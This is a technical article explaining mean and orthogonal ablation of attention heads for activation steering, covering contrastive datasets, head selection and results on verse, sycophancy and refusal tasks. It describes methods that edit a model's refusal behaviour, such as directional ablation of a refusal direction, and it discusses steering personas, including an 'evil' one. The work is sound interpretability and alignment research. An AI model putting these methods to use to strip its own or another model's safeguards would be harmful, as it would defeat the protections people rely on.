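# Mean ablation and orthogonal ablation of attention heads as ways to steer a language model

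## Attention heads and what it means to ablate them

Mean ablation and orthogonal ablation change what a language model writes without retraining it. Both act on attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information from one place in a text to another. Mean ablation replaces a head's output with a scaled average of outputs recorded beforehand on prompts that bring out the wanted behaviour. Orthogonal ablation subtracts the part of a head's output that points along one chosen direction and keeps the rest. A researcher might use these edits to move a model from prose to verse, to make it less sycophantic (less inclined to praise whatever the user likes), or to stop it declining harmless requests. This kind of editing is called activation steering, where an activation is any vector of numbers the network computes between input and output.

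"Ablation" means removal. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work, use the word for a test in which they remove a component and see what the model can no longer do. Mean ablation puts an average in place of what it removes, which makes the name slightly odd but is also why the method can steer a model.

### What a head computes and where the result goes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) defines the residual stream as the cumulative sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the attention heads and feed-forward layers add. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix turns the final state of the stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores at the last position determine which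 token comes next.

A head starts by multiplying the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value vector for that position. It then compares the query at the current position $t$ with the keys at that position and every earlier one. The comparisons become attention weights, positive numbers that sum to one, and the head output $z$ is the average of the values under those weights:

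$$z_t=\sum_{s\le t} a_{t,s}\,v_s,\qquad a_{t,s}=\operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. Suppose the prompt is "Respond in verse. What is truth?" At the final question mark, a head that puts nearly all its weight on "verse" will produce a $z$ that is nearly the value vector of "verse". That is how a fact about the requested style can reach the position where the answer begins.

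This $z$ is not yet in the form that later layers use. GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers; each $z$ holds 64 numbers, while the residual stream holds 768. The layer lays its twelve head outputs end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix, $W_O$. That comes to the same thing as giving each head its own slice of the matrix and adding up the products:

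$$x_t \leftarrow x_t+\sum_{i} W_O^{(i)} z_t^{(i)}$$

Successor heads are one example of what a head can contribute. Given "Monday", a successor head writes a vector that the unembedding matrix turns into a high score for "Tuesday", and the same head also advances numbers, months and letters. Gould and colleagues found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Even these heads do other jobs, so switching one on or off can affect more than one function.

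Once $W_O$ has mixed the heads together, every slice of the resulting vector contains a little of every head, so zeroing a slice doesn't remove a single head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake while auditing existing code, which zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's finished output. Huang compared the faulty edit with the correct one, which acts on $z$ before the output matrix, on a copying task in GPT-2 small. In this task, the model sees four words, then the first three again, and should supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects of the two edits correlated at only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. Anyone who steers by editing heads can make the same error, and it is easy to miss because the faulty edit still changes the model's output and yields a ranking.

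### Ablation as a test

The crudest version is zero ablation, also called a knockout, which sets $z$ to the zero vector. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) implements it by multiplying each head's term in the sum above by a factor, which is switched from 1 to 0 to ablate that head. The learned weights stay the same, but later layers take the residual stream as input, so their outputs change too. The test therefore measures the head's contribution along every path to the output.

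Researchers can limit an ablation's effect on later heads by holding those heads' attention weights fixed. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) runs each text through the model twice, first to record every head's attention weights, then to zero the head of interest while holding the other heads to their recorded weights. Later heads then attend to the same positions as before, and only the values they retrieve differ. In that study, ablation gave similar results with and without the fixed weights.

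Huang's results suggest that a drop in performance after ablation may not show that the ablated heads are specific to the task. Huang measured the log-probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy, because GPT-2 small answered none of the arithmetic questions in the control task correctly even before ablation. Huang zeroed heads one at a time on half of the copying examples, picked the five with the largest effects, and tested them on the other half. Zeroing these five lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats (units of natural-log probability) on average, compared with 0.029 for five heads chosen at random. None of 1,000 random draws did as much damage, so the effect is real. But the five heads also hurt arithmetic, and the margin by which they hurt copying more was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a bigger rerun), so some of the damage may be generic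 disruption.

Ablating random heads has become a common baseline for this reason. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), for instance, zeroes larger and larger sets of heads, up to half of the model's total, and compares each set with five random sets of the same size.

A small effect is hard to interpret too, because ablating a head can leave a behaviour almost unchanged even if the head contributes to it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) studied models that can detect when someone has steered their activations. Ablating the five heads that contributed most at any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%. Detection may be spread over many heads, or later components may compensate for the ablated ones, which is called self-repair.

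### The average and the remainder

Zero ablation has a further problem, which Huang also raises: the model never met an all-zero head output in training, so part of the damage may come from the strangeness of the value and have nothing to do with the lost computation. To see what is at stake, take a reference set of prompts, record $z$ on each of them at a given position, and call the average $\mu$. The output on any single prompt $p$ is then

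$$z(p)=\mu+r(p)$$

where $r(p)$ is whatever this prompt adds to the average or takes from it. Over the reference set the remainders cancel, by construction. The term $\mu$ is a constant that the head contributes whatever the text says, and the later layers learned their weights with that constant in place.

Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation, in its diagnostic form, sets $z$ to $\mu$ and so removes only the remainder: the head goes on supplying its usual constant but no longer responds to the input. Resampling ablation replaces $z$ with the output that the head gave on some other prompt $p'$, which keeps the constant and swaps one remainder for another. With invented numbers and a head output of only two dimensions:

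| Edit | Head output | Constant part | Prompt-dependent part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (9, 0) | (8, 2) | (1, −2) |
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) | removed | removed |
| Mean ablation | (8, 2) | (8, 2) | removed |
| Resampling ablation | (7, 3) | (8, 2) | (−1, 1), from another prompt |

In this example, the zero vector is much farther from the head's usual outputs than those outputs are from one another. Removing (8, 2) can make the model perform much worse even if the head was doing nothing useful for that prompt.

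Mean ablation can also insert a value that no text produces. For example, if a head outputs one vector for questions and a very different one for statements, its mean lies between the two. Resampling avoids this problem by inserting an output that the head computed on another prompt, but that output carries information about the other prompt and can push the model towards that prompt's answer. Experimenters therefore repeat the resampling with many prompts and average the effects. This differs from averaging the activations first because the later layers are not linear.

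### From testing a head to steering with it

The average $\mu$ includes whatever all the prompts in the reference set have in common, so mean ablation preserves it, while whatever varies among the prompts tends to cancel. If the set contains only requests for verse, the head's contribution to verse remains after ablation, making an important head seem to have little effect. Tests of a head's importance therefore use an average over neutral or mixed text.

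Steering uses this effect deliberately. The experimenter averages the head's output over contrastive prompts, which elicit the wanted behaviour, and substitutes that average for the head's output while the model processes an original prompt, which does not elicit it. Averaging largely removes the contrastive prompts' differing subject matter and keeps what they share. In the invented example, suppose half the reference set is prose requests, averaging (7, 0), and half is verse requests, averaging (9, 4), so the overall average is (8, 2). Overwriting the head's output with the verse average removes what is specific to the original prompt, as the diagnostic edit does. It also shifts the output by (1, 2) from the neutral point, which is half the difference between the verse and prose averages. The steering edit is therefore a mean ablation plus an insertion, even before the experimenter multiplies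 the average by a strength to increase its effect.

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) reports that ablation helps locate social bias but does not show which way to move the activations to reduce it. The paper therefore adds a step that a plain knockout lacks. It records a layer's activations on a counterfactual version of the input, inserts them into the run on the actual input, and measures how far the prediction moves. This edit covers a whole layer's activations, but the same reasoning applies to single heads.

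This kind of measurement belongs to causal mediation analysis, which studies the internal quantities, or mediators, through which a change of input affects the output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller et al., 2024) sorts the interpretability literature by the kind of mediator each study uses, such as neurons, attention heads, or directions that do not line up with single neurons. The two steering edits also differ in their mediator, since mean ablation replaces a head's whole output while orthogonal ablation removes one direction.

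*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper by Geiger and colleagues, argues that if one knows which component stores a variable, one can control the behaviour by setting that component. It also warns that steering can take activations off the distribution that real inputs produce. This is the same objection that applies to zero ablation, and it is especially relevant to steering edits that multiply the inserted average several times over.

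### Where the two names come from

Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method by Li and colleagues, steers individual heads using averages from contrasting examples. It picks heads with linear probes (simple classifiers trained on head outputs) and adds the difference between two averages to each head's output. A later line of work picks heads by their causal effect on the response, and tests overwriting a head's output as well as adding to it. *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, a workshop paper presented by Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues in July 2025, examines where in a model to steer when the output is free-form text. Its abstract describes a way of selecting heads but mentions neither overwriting their outputs nor adding to them. A talk abstract for MIT CSAIL's *ML Tea* reports that the project ran over 5,400 experiments on three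 models and three tasks.

The method reappeared in February 2026 as Generative Causal Mediation (GCM) in Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues' preprint *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, which was revised and retitled in April. The February version reports 16,200 experiments, covering every combination of five ways of choosing heads, three models, three tasks, 120 pairings of strength and number of heads, and three steering methods. With one steering method the total would be 5,400, so the earlier experiments may have used only one, though this is inferred from the arithmetic.

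The February preprint uses ablation in both of its senses. It uses zero-vector knockouts diagnostically, as one way of ranking heads. Heads that knockouts ranked highly did not, overall, steer better than heads picked at random, so a head's importance to the model's behaviour is a separate question from its usefulness for steering. The preprint also steers by overwriting a head with the scaled average over contrastive prompts. It calls this edit "mean steering", which Sankaranarayanan and colleagues credit to a 2023 paper by Nanda and colleagues on grokking, the sudden late onset of generalisation in training. The word "ablation" appears only as the heading of a column that lists all three steering methods. It seems to mean little more than "intervention" there, since one of the methods, difference-in-means steering, adds a vector to the head output and removes nothing. "Mean ablation" is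 still a fair description of the overwriting edit, but the preprint doesn't use that name.

The February preprint does not use the term "orthogonal ablation", and none of its three steering methods simply projects out a direction. The closest is representation fine-tuning, which replaces the part of a head's output that lies in a learned subspace with a learned value. With a one-dimensional subspace and a replacement value of zero, the formula becomes orthogonal ablation, but the preprint does not test that case.

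The projection comes from work on the residual stream. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi and colleagues, calls it directional ablation, and *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) credits them with proposing it. *Centered Ablation* (2026) describes it as the most used edit of a model's activations. The word "orthogonal" fits because the operation, as described in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), projects an activation onto the orthogonal complement of the direction, which is the set of all vectors at right angles to it.

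Here too, the same operation serves as both a test and a steering tool. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses the projection to test whether a direction is necessary for a response mode that it calls derailing. Removing the direction from the residual stream at all 80 layers cut the number of derailed responses from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one split of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23. This shows that the direction accounts for most of the derailing but not all of it. Removing the direction also steers the model toward fewer derailed responses, although the intervention was on the residual stream and not on any single head.

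## Building the contrastive dataset and computing the averages

Mean ablation and orthogonal ablation both start from the same recordings of attention head outputs. The experimenter writes pairs of prompts, has the model answer each one, and checks that the two answers in a pair differ in the intended way. The experimenter then records every head's output on the prompts and averages the outputs separately for each side of the pairs. Mistakes in these steps carry over into the edit, because the averages are its only source of information about the behaviour.

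### Writing the pairs and generating the responses

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) built three datasets of 50 pairs each for *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, the retitled GCM preprint, and used them on all three of their models.

| Task | Original prompt | Contrastive prompt | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verse | "Respond in prose." and a question | "Respond in verse." and the same question | prose / verse |
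| Less sycophancy | a haiku, then "I love this haiku. Critique it for me." | the same, with "hate" for "love" | praise / criticism |
| Refusal | a request that the model helps with | the same request with one token changed | help / refusal |

GPT-4o wrote the questions in the verse set, under instructions that they have no objective answer and need only about 30 words in reply. The haikus came from a poetry website, with its owner's permission. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues wrote the refusal pairs by hand, changing a different token in each pair. "Verse" and "hate" occur in every contrastive prompt of their respective sets, so those averages contain the effect of the word itself along with the effect of the behaviour. In the refusal set, the effects of the individual words tend to cancel, which leaves what the words have in common.

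The model then answered every prompt by greedy decoding, always picking the highest-scoring token. Each prompt therefore has exactly one response, and any difference between the two responses in a pair must come from the prompts rather than random sampling. The responses are about 128 tokens long. GCM uses them to rank heads, but the averages are computed from the prompts alone.

The model's answers are also needed to confirm that each pair works. A model can fail to follow "Respond in verse", and a pair with two prose answers would add activations from prose to the verse average. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report that their small changes of wording did produce the differences in behaviour. If there are too many pairs to read by hand, a second language model can judge them, and the experimenter can drop the pairs that fail.

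Some prompts should be kept out of the averages. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) uses separate examples for finding the features to steer, tuning the steering strength and running the final test, so that the test measures more than the fit to the original examples.

### The two averages and the direction between them

Let $p_i^{c}$ and $p_i^{o}$ be the contrastive and original prompts of pair $i$, and let $z_h(p)$ be the output of head $h$ on prompt $p$ at a chosen token position. With $N$ pairs, the contrastive mean and the original mean are

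$$\mu_h^{c}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_h(p_i^{c}),\qquad \mu_h^{o}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_h(p_i^{o})$$

and the difference between them, with its version scaled to length one, is

$$d_h=\mu_h^{c}-\mu_h^{o},\qquad u_h=\frac{d_h}{\lVert d_h\rVert}$$

Mean ablation inserts $\mu_h^{c}$, difference-in-means steering adds $d_h$, and orthogonal ablation removes the component along $u_h$. In the invented example from the previous section, the verse average was (9, 4) and the prose average was (7, 0), so $d_h$ is (2, 4), its length is about 4.47, and $u_h$ is about (0.45, 0.89).

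*Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) computes $u_h$ this way for individual heads, using 140 pairs per behaviour. The texts in each pair end differently, with one answer sticking to the facts and the other giving in to the user.

Because both sums run over the same pairs, $d_h$ is also the average of the differences within each pair. The arithmetic would work without pairs, as *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* points out, since two labelled piles of text are enough to subtract one mean from another. Matching helps because it controls what cancels. As a simplification, suppose that a head's output is a sum of separate contributions:

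$$z_h(p_i^{c})=m+q_i+b+e_i^{c},\qquad z_h(p_i^{o})=m+q_i+e_i^{o}$$

Here $m$ is constant, $q_i$ comes from the subject matter of pair $i$, $b$ from the behaviour, and $e_i$ from everything else. Writing averages with a bar gives

$$\mu_h^{c}=m+\bar q+b+\bar e^{c},\qquad d_h=b+(\bar e^{c}-\bar e^{o})$$

The subject matter cancels out of $d_h$, but the contrastive mean still contains $\bar q$, the part that the subjects have in common. The verse prompts share little beyond being short, open questions. The sycophancy prompts are all about a haiku, so replacing a head's output with their mean while the model reviews a cover letter would insert some haiku-related content. Computing $d_h$ therefore requires well-matched pairs, and mean ablation also requires the pairs to cover varied subjects.

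### What else differs between the two sets

The term $\bar e^{c}-\bar e^{o}$ contains every systematic difference other than the behaviour, and adding more pairs of the same kind does not shrink it. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a formality pair that contrasts a professional email about quarterly performance with a text to a friend about the quarter. The prompts differ in medium and reader as well as formality, so $d_h$ would contain all three differences.

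A topic that occurs mostly on one side has the same effect. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced such a topic and steered the residual stream. For ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench, they built vectors from two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single topic group. Each vector was the target concept's mean minus the average of all the concepts' means. With the skewed data, the vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849 (1 would mean identical directions). The score for the steered text, which combines presence of the concept, instruction-following and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306.

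When Xenos and colleagues projected the topic direction out of the skewed vector, the score rose to 0.583. The vector had contained the concept, along with a larger amount of topic. This fix applies the same projection as orthogonal ablation to the steering vector instead of the model's activations, and it requires knowing what the unwanted topic is.

Balanced data prevents the problem. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) pairs each of 100 harmless instructions with 100 refusal templates for one side and 100 compliance templates for the other, which yields 10,000 examples per side. Every instruction occurs equally often on both sides, so the two sides don't differ in topic. They can still differ in the wording of the templates. For example, if the refusals were consistently longer, the difference between the two averages would partly reflect length.

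An error that is harder to notice is when the difference between the averages captures a proxy for the behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors meant to improve a model's reasoning about whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The obvious contrast, between examples the model gets right and examples it gets wrong, is misleading if the wrong answers are mostly in one of the two classes. Subtracting the averages then gives roughly the difference between the classes, so the vector changes which label the model prefers without changing how it reasons. Extracting the direction by principal component analysis (finding the direction of greatest variation) failed in the same way. One remedy the paper proposes is to balance right and wrong answers within each class.

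The haiku pairs carry a similar risk because they vary the user's stated opinion, which measures sycophancy only if the model follows that opinion. If the model gives both users the same fair critique, its behaviour doesn't differ within the pair. If it does follow the opinion, its criticism after "I hate this haiku" is as sycophantic as its praise after "I love this haiku". The difference between the averages then points from agreeing with a user who likes the haiku to agreeing with one who dislikes it. Steering in that direction may make the model more critical without making it more independent of the user.

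The evaluation would not reveal this, because the judge checks whether the steered response points out more flaws or offers more suggestions than the unsteered one, and a merely harsher response would also do that. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues describe the task as mediated by the sentiment of the user's opinion, and they found it very easy. Steering a random 3% of the heads was enough for 100% success on the original dataset, though success on other sycophancy data was only 10 to 30%. Both results would make sense if the edit mainly changed sentiment.

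Questions with correct answers give a cleaner measure of sycophancy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) counts how often a model abandons an initially correct answer after the user challenges it. Poems have no correct answer, but a third prompt that asks for a critique without stating an opinion could serve as a reference. A non-sycophantic model should respond similarly to all three prompts.

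### Which token positions to read

A head produces an output at every token of the prompt, and the experimenter has to choose which outputs to average. Each output depends only on the current token and earlier ones, so the two prompts of a haiku pair give identical outputs until the word "love" or "hate", and $d_h$ is exactly zero throughout the poem. In the verse set the instruction comes first, so the outputs can differ at every token after it.

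Many experimenters read activations at the last token of the prompt, where the head can draw on the whole prompt and the model is about to choose the first word of its answer. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reads the residual stream there. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) uses questions with two options, "(A)" and "(B)", and reads the residual stream at the letter of the chosen option. The letter differs between the two sides of each pair, and its effect cancels only if A and B stand for the behaviour equally often. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) avoids this by ending both prompts of a pair with the same answer token.

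Xenos and colleagues instead average over all the tokens of a prompt. Suppose a haiku prompt has 40 tokens, and the last ten start at the word "love" or "hate". Averaging over all 40 gives a difference a quarter as large as averaging over the last ten, but in the same direction. The contrastive mean changes much more, because three quarters of it now comes from the text of the poem.

GCM keeps a separate average for each token position, which preserves the most information but works only if positions correspond across prompts. Swapping one token for another keeps both prompts in a pair the same length, but haikus and questions vary in length between pairs, so the twentieth token may fall in the middle of one poem and after the end of another. Counting from the start aligns "Respond in verse" across prompts but misaligns their endings, while counting back from the end aligns "Critique it for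 me" and the markers that close the user's turn. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues do not say how they aligned prompts of unequal length, so anyone repeating the work has to choose. Counting from the end seems safer because it makes the tokens just before the answer comparable. Padding the shorter prompts on the left achieves this, provided the padding is excluded from the averages.

One can read a vector at one position and apply it at another. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses separate symbols for the two positions, but in its main experiments sets both to the position just before the answer. A vector recorded there may work better for the first word of a response than for the hundredth.

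### How many pairs to use

Activation Addition, an early steering method, subtracts the activations of a single pair, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) recounts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) moved to hundreds of varied pairs to reduce noise. The gain is easy to estimate. If the differences within pairs scatter around the true difference $d$ with total variance $\sigma^2$, and the pairs are independent, then the direction estimated from $N$ pairs has a cosine similarity with the true one of roughly

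$$\cos\theta\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/(N\lVert d\rVert^2)}}$$

For example, if 100 pairs gave a cosine similarity of 0.9, the formula would give about 0.82 for 50 pairs, the number GCM uses, and about 0.95 for 200. Fewer pairs are enough if they are closely matched, because their differences vary less. A head that barely responds to the contrast requires more pairs because its $d$ is small.

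An imperfect direction can still steer well. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) steers pruned reasoning models (models with some of their weights removed), which often fail to finish their answers. In one such model, steering raised the share of finished answers from 34.2% to between 52.9% and 57.6%. Using 50 examples per class worked about as well as using 100 or the full set.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that larger datasets steered better even though the raw difference between the two sides shrank. The noise model predicts this shrinkage, because with few pairs, part of the measured difference is noise, which makes the difference vector longer. A long vector therefore doesn't indicate good data, and the paper recommends collecting more pairs rather than looking for extreme ones.

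Agreement among the pairs' difference vectors is a better check. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered the residual stream of Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets and found that steering was more reliable when these vectors pointed in similar directions. If they do not, the prompts may mix several behaviours, or a single direction may describe the behaviour poorly.

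### Whether to normalise the vectors

Normalising a vector means scaling it to length one. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) gives the usual reason for doing this, which is to separate the vector's direction from its size so that the multiplier alone sets the strength. Strengths can then be compared between behaviours.

With many heads, though, the lengths of the differences between the averages matter. If the two averages differ by 0.1 in one head and by 5 in another, normalising would give both heads an equally large push, although the first hardly responds to the contrast. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also notes that activations tend to grow larger in later layers, so a push of fixed length would be relatively strong early in the model and weak near the end.

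Normalising affects mean ablation more drastically. It shrinks the verse average (9, 4), which has a length of about 9.8, to (0.91, 0.41). Overwriting the head's output with that vector is close to zero ablation, and restoring the recorded length would take a strength of nearly ten.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tried all three of their steering methods with and without normalising. Normalising improved representation fine-tuning, which they train on the desired responses, but worsened mean steering and difference-in-means steering. They therefore kept the original lengths for these two untrained methods. Orthogonal ablation requires normalising, because its formula removes the right amount only if the direction has length one.

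## Choosing which attention heads to edit

After recording the averages, the experimenter chooses which heads to edit. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model, has 1,024 heads, and editing heads unrelated to the behaviour risks damaging the text for no gain. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compare five ways of choosing: activation patching, attribution patching, knockouts, linear probes and random choice. The first four score every head, and the experimenter edits the highest-scoring few per cent.

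### Activation patching and the indirect effect

Activation patching runs the model on one prompt while giving a single head the output it had on another. Take the pair "Respond in prose. What is truth?" and "Respond in verse. What is truth?". The experimenter first runs the model on the verse prompt and records the head's output, $z_h^{c}$. The experimenter then runs it on the prose prompt and inserts $z_h^{c}$ in place of what the head computes there. Everything else in the model works as usual, so later layers can react to the change. The measurement is how likely the patched model is to give the verse answer rather than the prose answer, both of which the unedited model wrote earlier. GCM defines the indirect effect of head $h$ as

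$$\mathrm{IE}_h=\log\pi(r^{c}\mid p^{o},\,z_h\leftarrow z_h^{c})-\log\pi(r^{o}\mid p^{o},\,z_h\leftarrow z_h^{c})$$

where $p^{o}$ is the original prompt, $r^{c}$ and $r^{o}$ are the contrastive and original responses, $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to a whole response, and the arrow marks the replacement.

The experimenter feeds each stored response to the model and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The model generates no text, so no judge has to read any output. The sum covers the whole response, which matters because verse is a property of many tokens together. *COMPASS* (2026), which steers models on short-answer maths questions, also ranks heads by their effect on the output, but uses only the first generated token. That takes less compute, but the first word of a poem may be a poor guide to whether the rest will be verse.

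As printed, GCM's formula scores a head by the log-probability gap between the two answers after patching, without subtracting the gap from the unpatched run. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025), which studies models that read images as well as text, does subtract it. With invented numbers, suppose that on the prose prompt the verse answer has a log-probability of −260 and the prose answer −90, a gap of −170. Patching head A moves the gap to −145, and patching head B moves it to −168. GCM's formula scores the heads −145 and −168, while subtracting the unpatched gap gives 25 and 2. Both methods rank the heads the same way because the unpatched gap is the same for every head, but only the subtracted scores show how little effect head B has.

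*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* also differs in inserting the head's average output over many prompts, which is closer to what mean ablation does. GCM ranks heads using the output from the matching prompt, which includes details of that particular question, but then steers with an average in which most of those details cancel out.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every head and every pair. For Llama-3.1-8B and 50 pairs, that is at least 51,200 patched runs. Attribution patching estimates all the scores together from a gradient. Let $f(z_h)$ be the log-probability of the contrastive response minus that of the original response, as a function of the head's output on the original prompt. The first-order Taylor expansion around the unpatched output $z_h^{o}$ is

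$$f(z_h^{c})\approx f(z_h^{o})+\nabla f(z_h^{o})\cdot(z_h^{c}-z_h^{o})$$

The left side is the indirect effect as GCM defines it, and $f(z_h^{o})$ is the unpatched gap. The estimated change due to patching is therefore

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_h=\nabla f(z_h^{o})\cdot(z_h^{c}-z_h^{o})$$

For each pair of prompts, we get the outputs of all the heads from one forward pass on each prompt, and all the gradients from one backward pass. Fifty pairs take 100 forward passes and 50 backward passes, however many heads the model has.

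The February GCM preprint reverses the last factor, printing it as $z_h^{o}-z_h^{c}$. Used as printed, the formula would reverse the ranking and put the heads that push hardest towards prose at the top. The error is probably only in the printed formula, because attribution patching steered about as well as activation patching in the experiments, which would be unlikely with a reversed ranking. An implementation based on the preprint needs the order given above.

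The approximation assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in the head's output. The estimate will sometimes be wrong, because replacing the whole output can be a large change and later layers are not linear. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the estimate correlated strongly with the true effect in many cases, though less strongly in the first and last layers.

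### Knockouts and linear probes

A knockout score uses the same formula as activation patching but inserts the zero vector, so it requires no contrastive prompt. A head ranks highly if removing it makes the verse answer more likely relative to the prose answer. On a prose prompt, such a head was probably helping to keep the answer in prose. The score doesn't measure what the head contributes on a verse prompt, which is what mean ablation inserts.

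The linear probes follow Inference-Time Intervention. The experimenter joins each prompt to its response, records every head's output at the final token, and trains a linear classifier for each head to tell the two kinds of text apart. The experimenter uses four fifths of the texts for training and ranks the heads by accuracy on the rest. Fifty pairs give 100 texts, which leaves only 20 for validation, so accuracy changes in steps of five percentage points and many heads are likely to tie.

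A probe finds heads whose outputs differ between the two kinds of text, but the model may not use that difference. In *COMPASS*, steering the heads whose probes best predicted whether an answer was correct improved accuracy little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, the best probe on a Llama model reached a validation accuracy of 0.785, but steering the selected heads did not produce the intended gain. Probe accuracy may also fail to narrow the choice to a few heads. *LocUS* (2026) found high probe accuracy across many heads and layers.

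### How the five methods compare

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran their 16,200 experiments on SOLAR-10.7B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B. A response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for the behaviour, fluency and relevance. The first column of numbers below is their overall average. The other two are averages of their results by model and task for two of the three edits.

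| How heads were chosen | All three edits | Mean ablation | Difference-in-means steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Attribution patching | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Linear probes | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Random choice | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Knockouts | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Each average covers ten strengths and twelve fractions of heads, which are every whole percentage from 1% to 10%, plus 50% and 100%. At 100% every method edits the same heads, which brings the averages closer together. The averages also include many settings that perform poorly, so the 0.40 average is far below what a tuned edit can reach. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report at least 80% success with edits to at most 5% of heads for every combination of model and task except refusal on SOLAR.

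Choosing heads by knockout does badly overall mainly because it does badly with mean ablation and representation fine-tuning. With difference-in-means steering, it beat both probes and random choice, and for verse on Qwen it had the highest average of the five methods (0.36, against 0.28 for activation patching). A ranking of heads that is poor for one edit can therefore be decent for another, so it makes sense to test a selection method with the edit one intends to use.

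The advantage of patching over probes is also small under mean ablation. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared patching and knockouts with two baselines, random choice and probes, on each model and task, which gives 18 comparisons per edit. Under mean ablation, at least one of the three causal methods was significantly better than random choice in all nine comparisons, but better than probes in only five of nine, for a total of 78%. Under difference-in-means steering, the wins were nine and eight, for a total of 94%. In both cases, a patching method was always among the winners. The total fell to 44% for representation fine-tuning, perhaps because training can partly make up for badly chosen heads.

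Probes sometimes beat activation patching by a wide margin. Under mean ablation, probe-chosen heads averaged 0.45 on verse for Qwen, against 0.20 for activation patching, and 0.33 against 0.13 for SOLAR. They also scored higher on sycophancy for SOLAR, at 0.61 against 0.46. One possible reason for the verse results is that the probe reads a head after the complete response, so it may favour heads that track the form of the text. But the same heads did poorly when the edit added the difference between the averages, scoring 0.17 against 0.28 for Qwen and 0.15 against 0.46 for SOLAR. An explanation would therefore have to be specific to overwriting a head's output, and the experiments do not provide one.

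The sycophancy task is a weak test of any selection method, because a random 3% of heads was enough on the original data. The whole comparison is also limited because it measures success on the same 50 prompts used to rank the heads and compute the averages. Across all tasks, the significance test of activation patching against probes gives a p-value of about $10^{-43}$, but it treats 3,240 matched settings as independent pairs. Neighbouring settings share prompts, vectors and most of their heads, so the p-value greatly understates the real uncertainty.

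### How few heads carry a behaviour

Several studies suggest that behaviours are often spread unevenly across heads, which makes editing only 5% of them a more reasonable plan. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) traced six personas, including humorous, sycophantic and "evil" ones, to three heads in a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B and three in a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Within each model, the same three heads ranked highest for every persona.

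Izawa and colleagues located these heads by geometry, without patching. They first computed a difference-in-means direction for each persona at every layer of the residual stream, and found that it turned sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen, 14 in Llama) and then stayed nearly constant. Within that layer they scored each head by how far its contribution pointed the same way as the layer's total. With $d_i$ for the difference between a head's two averages and $W_O^{(i)}$ for its slice of the output matrix, the score is

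$$s_i=\Big\langle W_O^{(i)}d_i,\ \sum_j W_O^{(j)}d_j\Big\rangle$$

The scores in a layer add up to the squared length of the total, so each score is one head's share of that sum. A negative score means that the head's output partly cancels the others' combined output. Computing the scores requires only recorded averages, so it takes less compute than patching, but the scores don't show whether later layers use a head's output.

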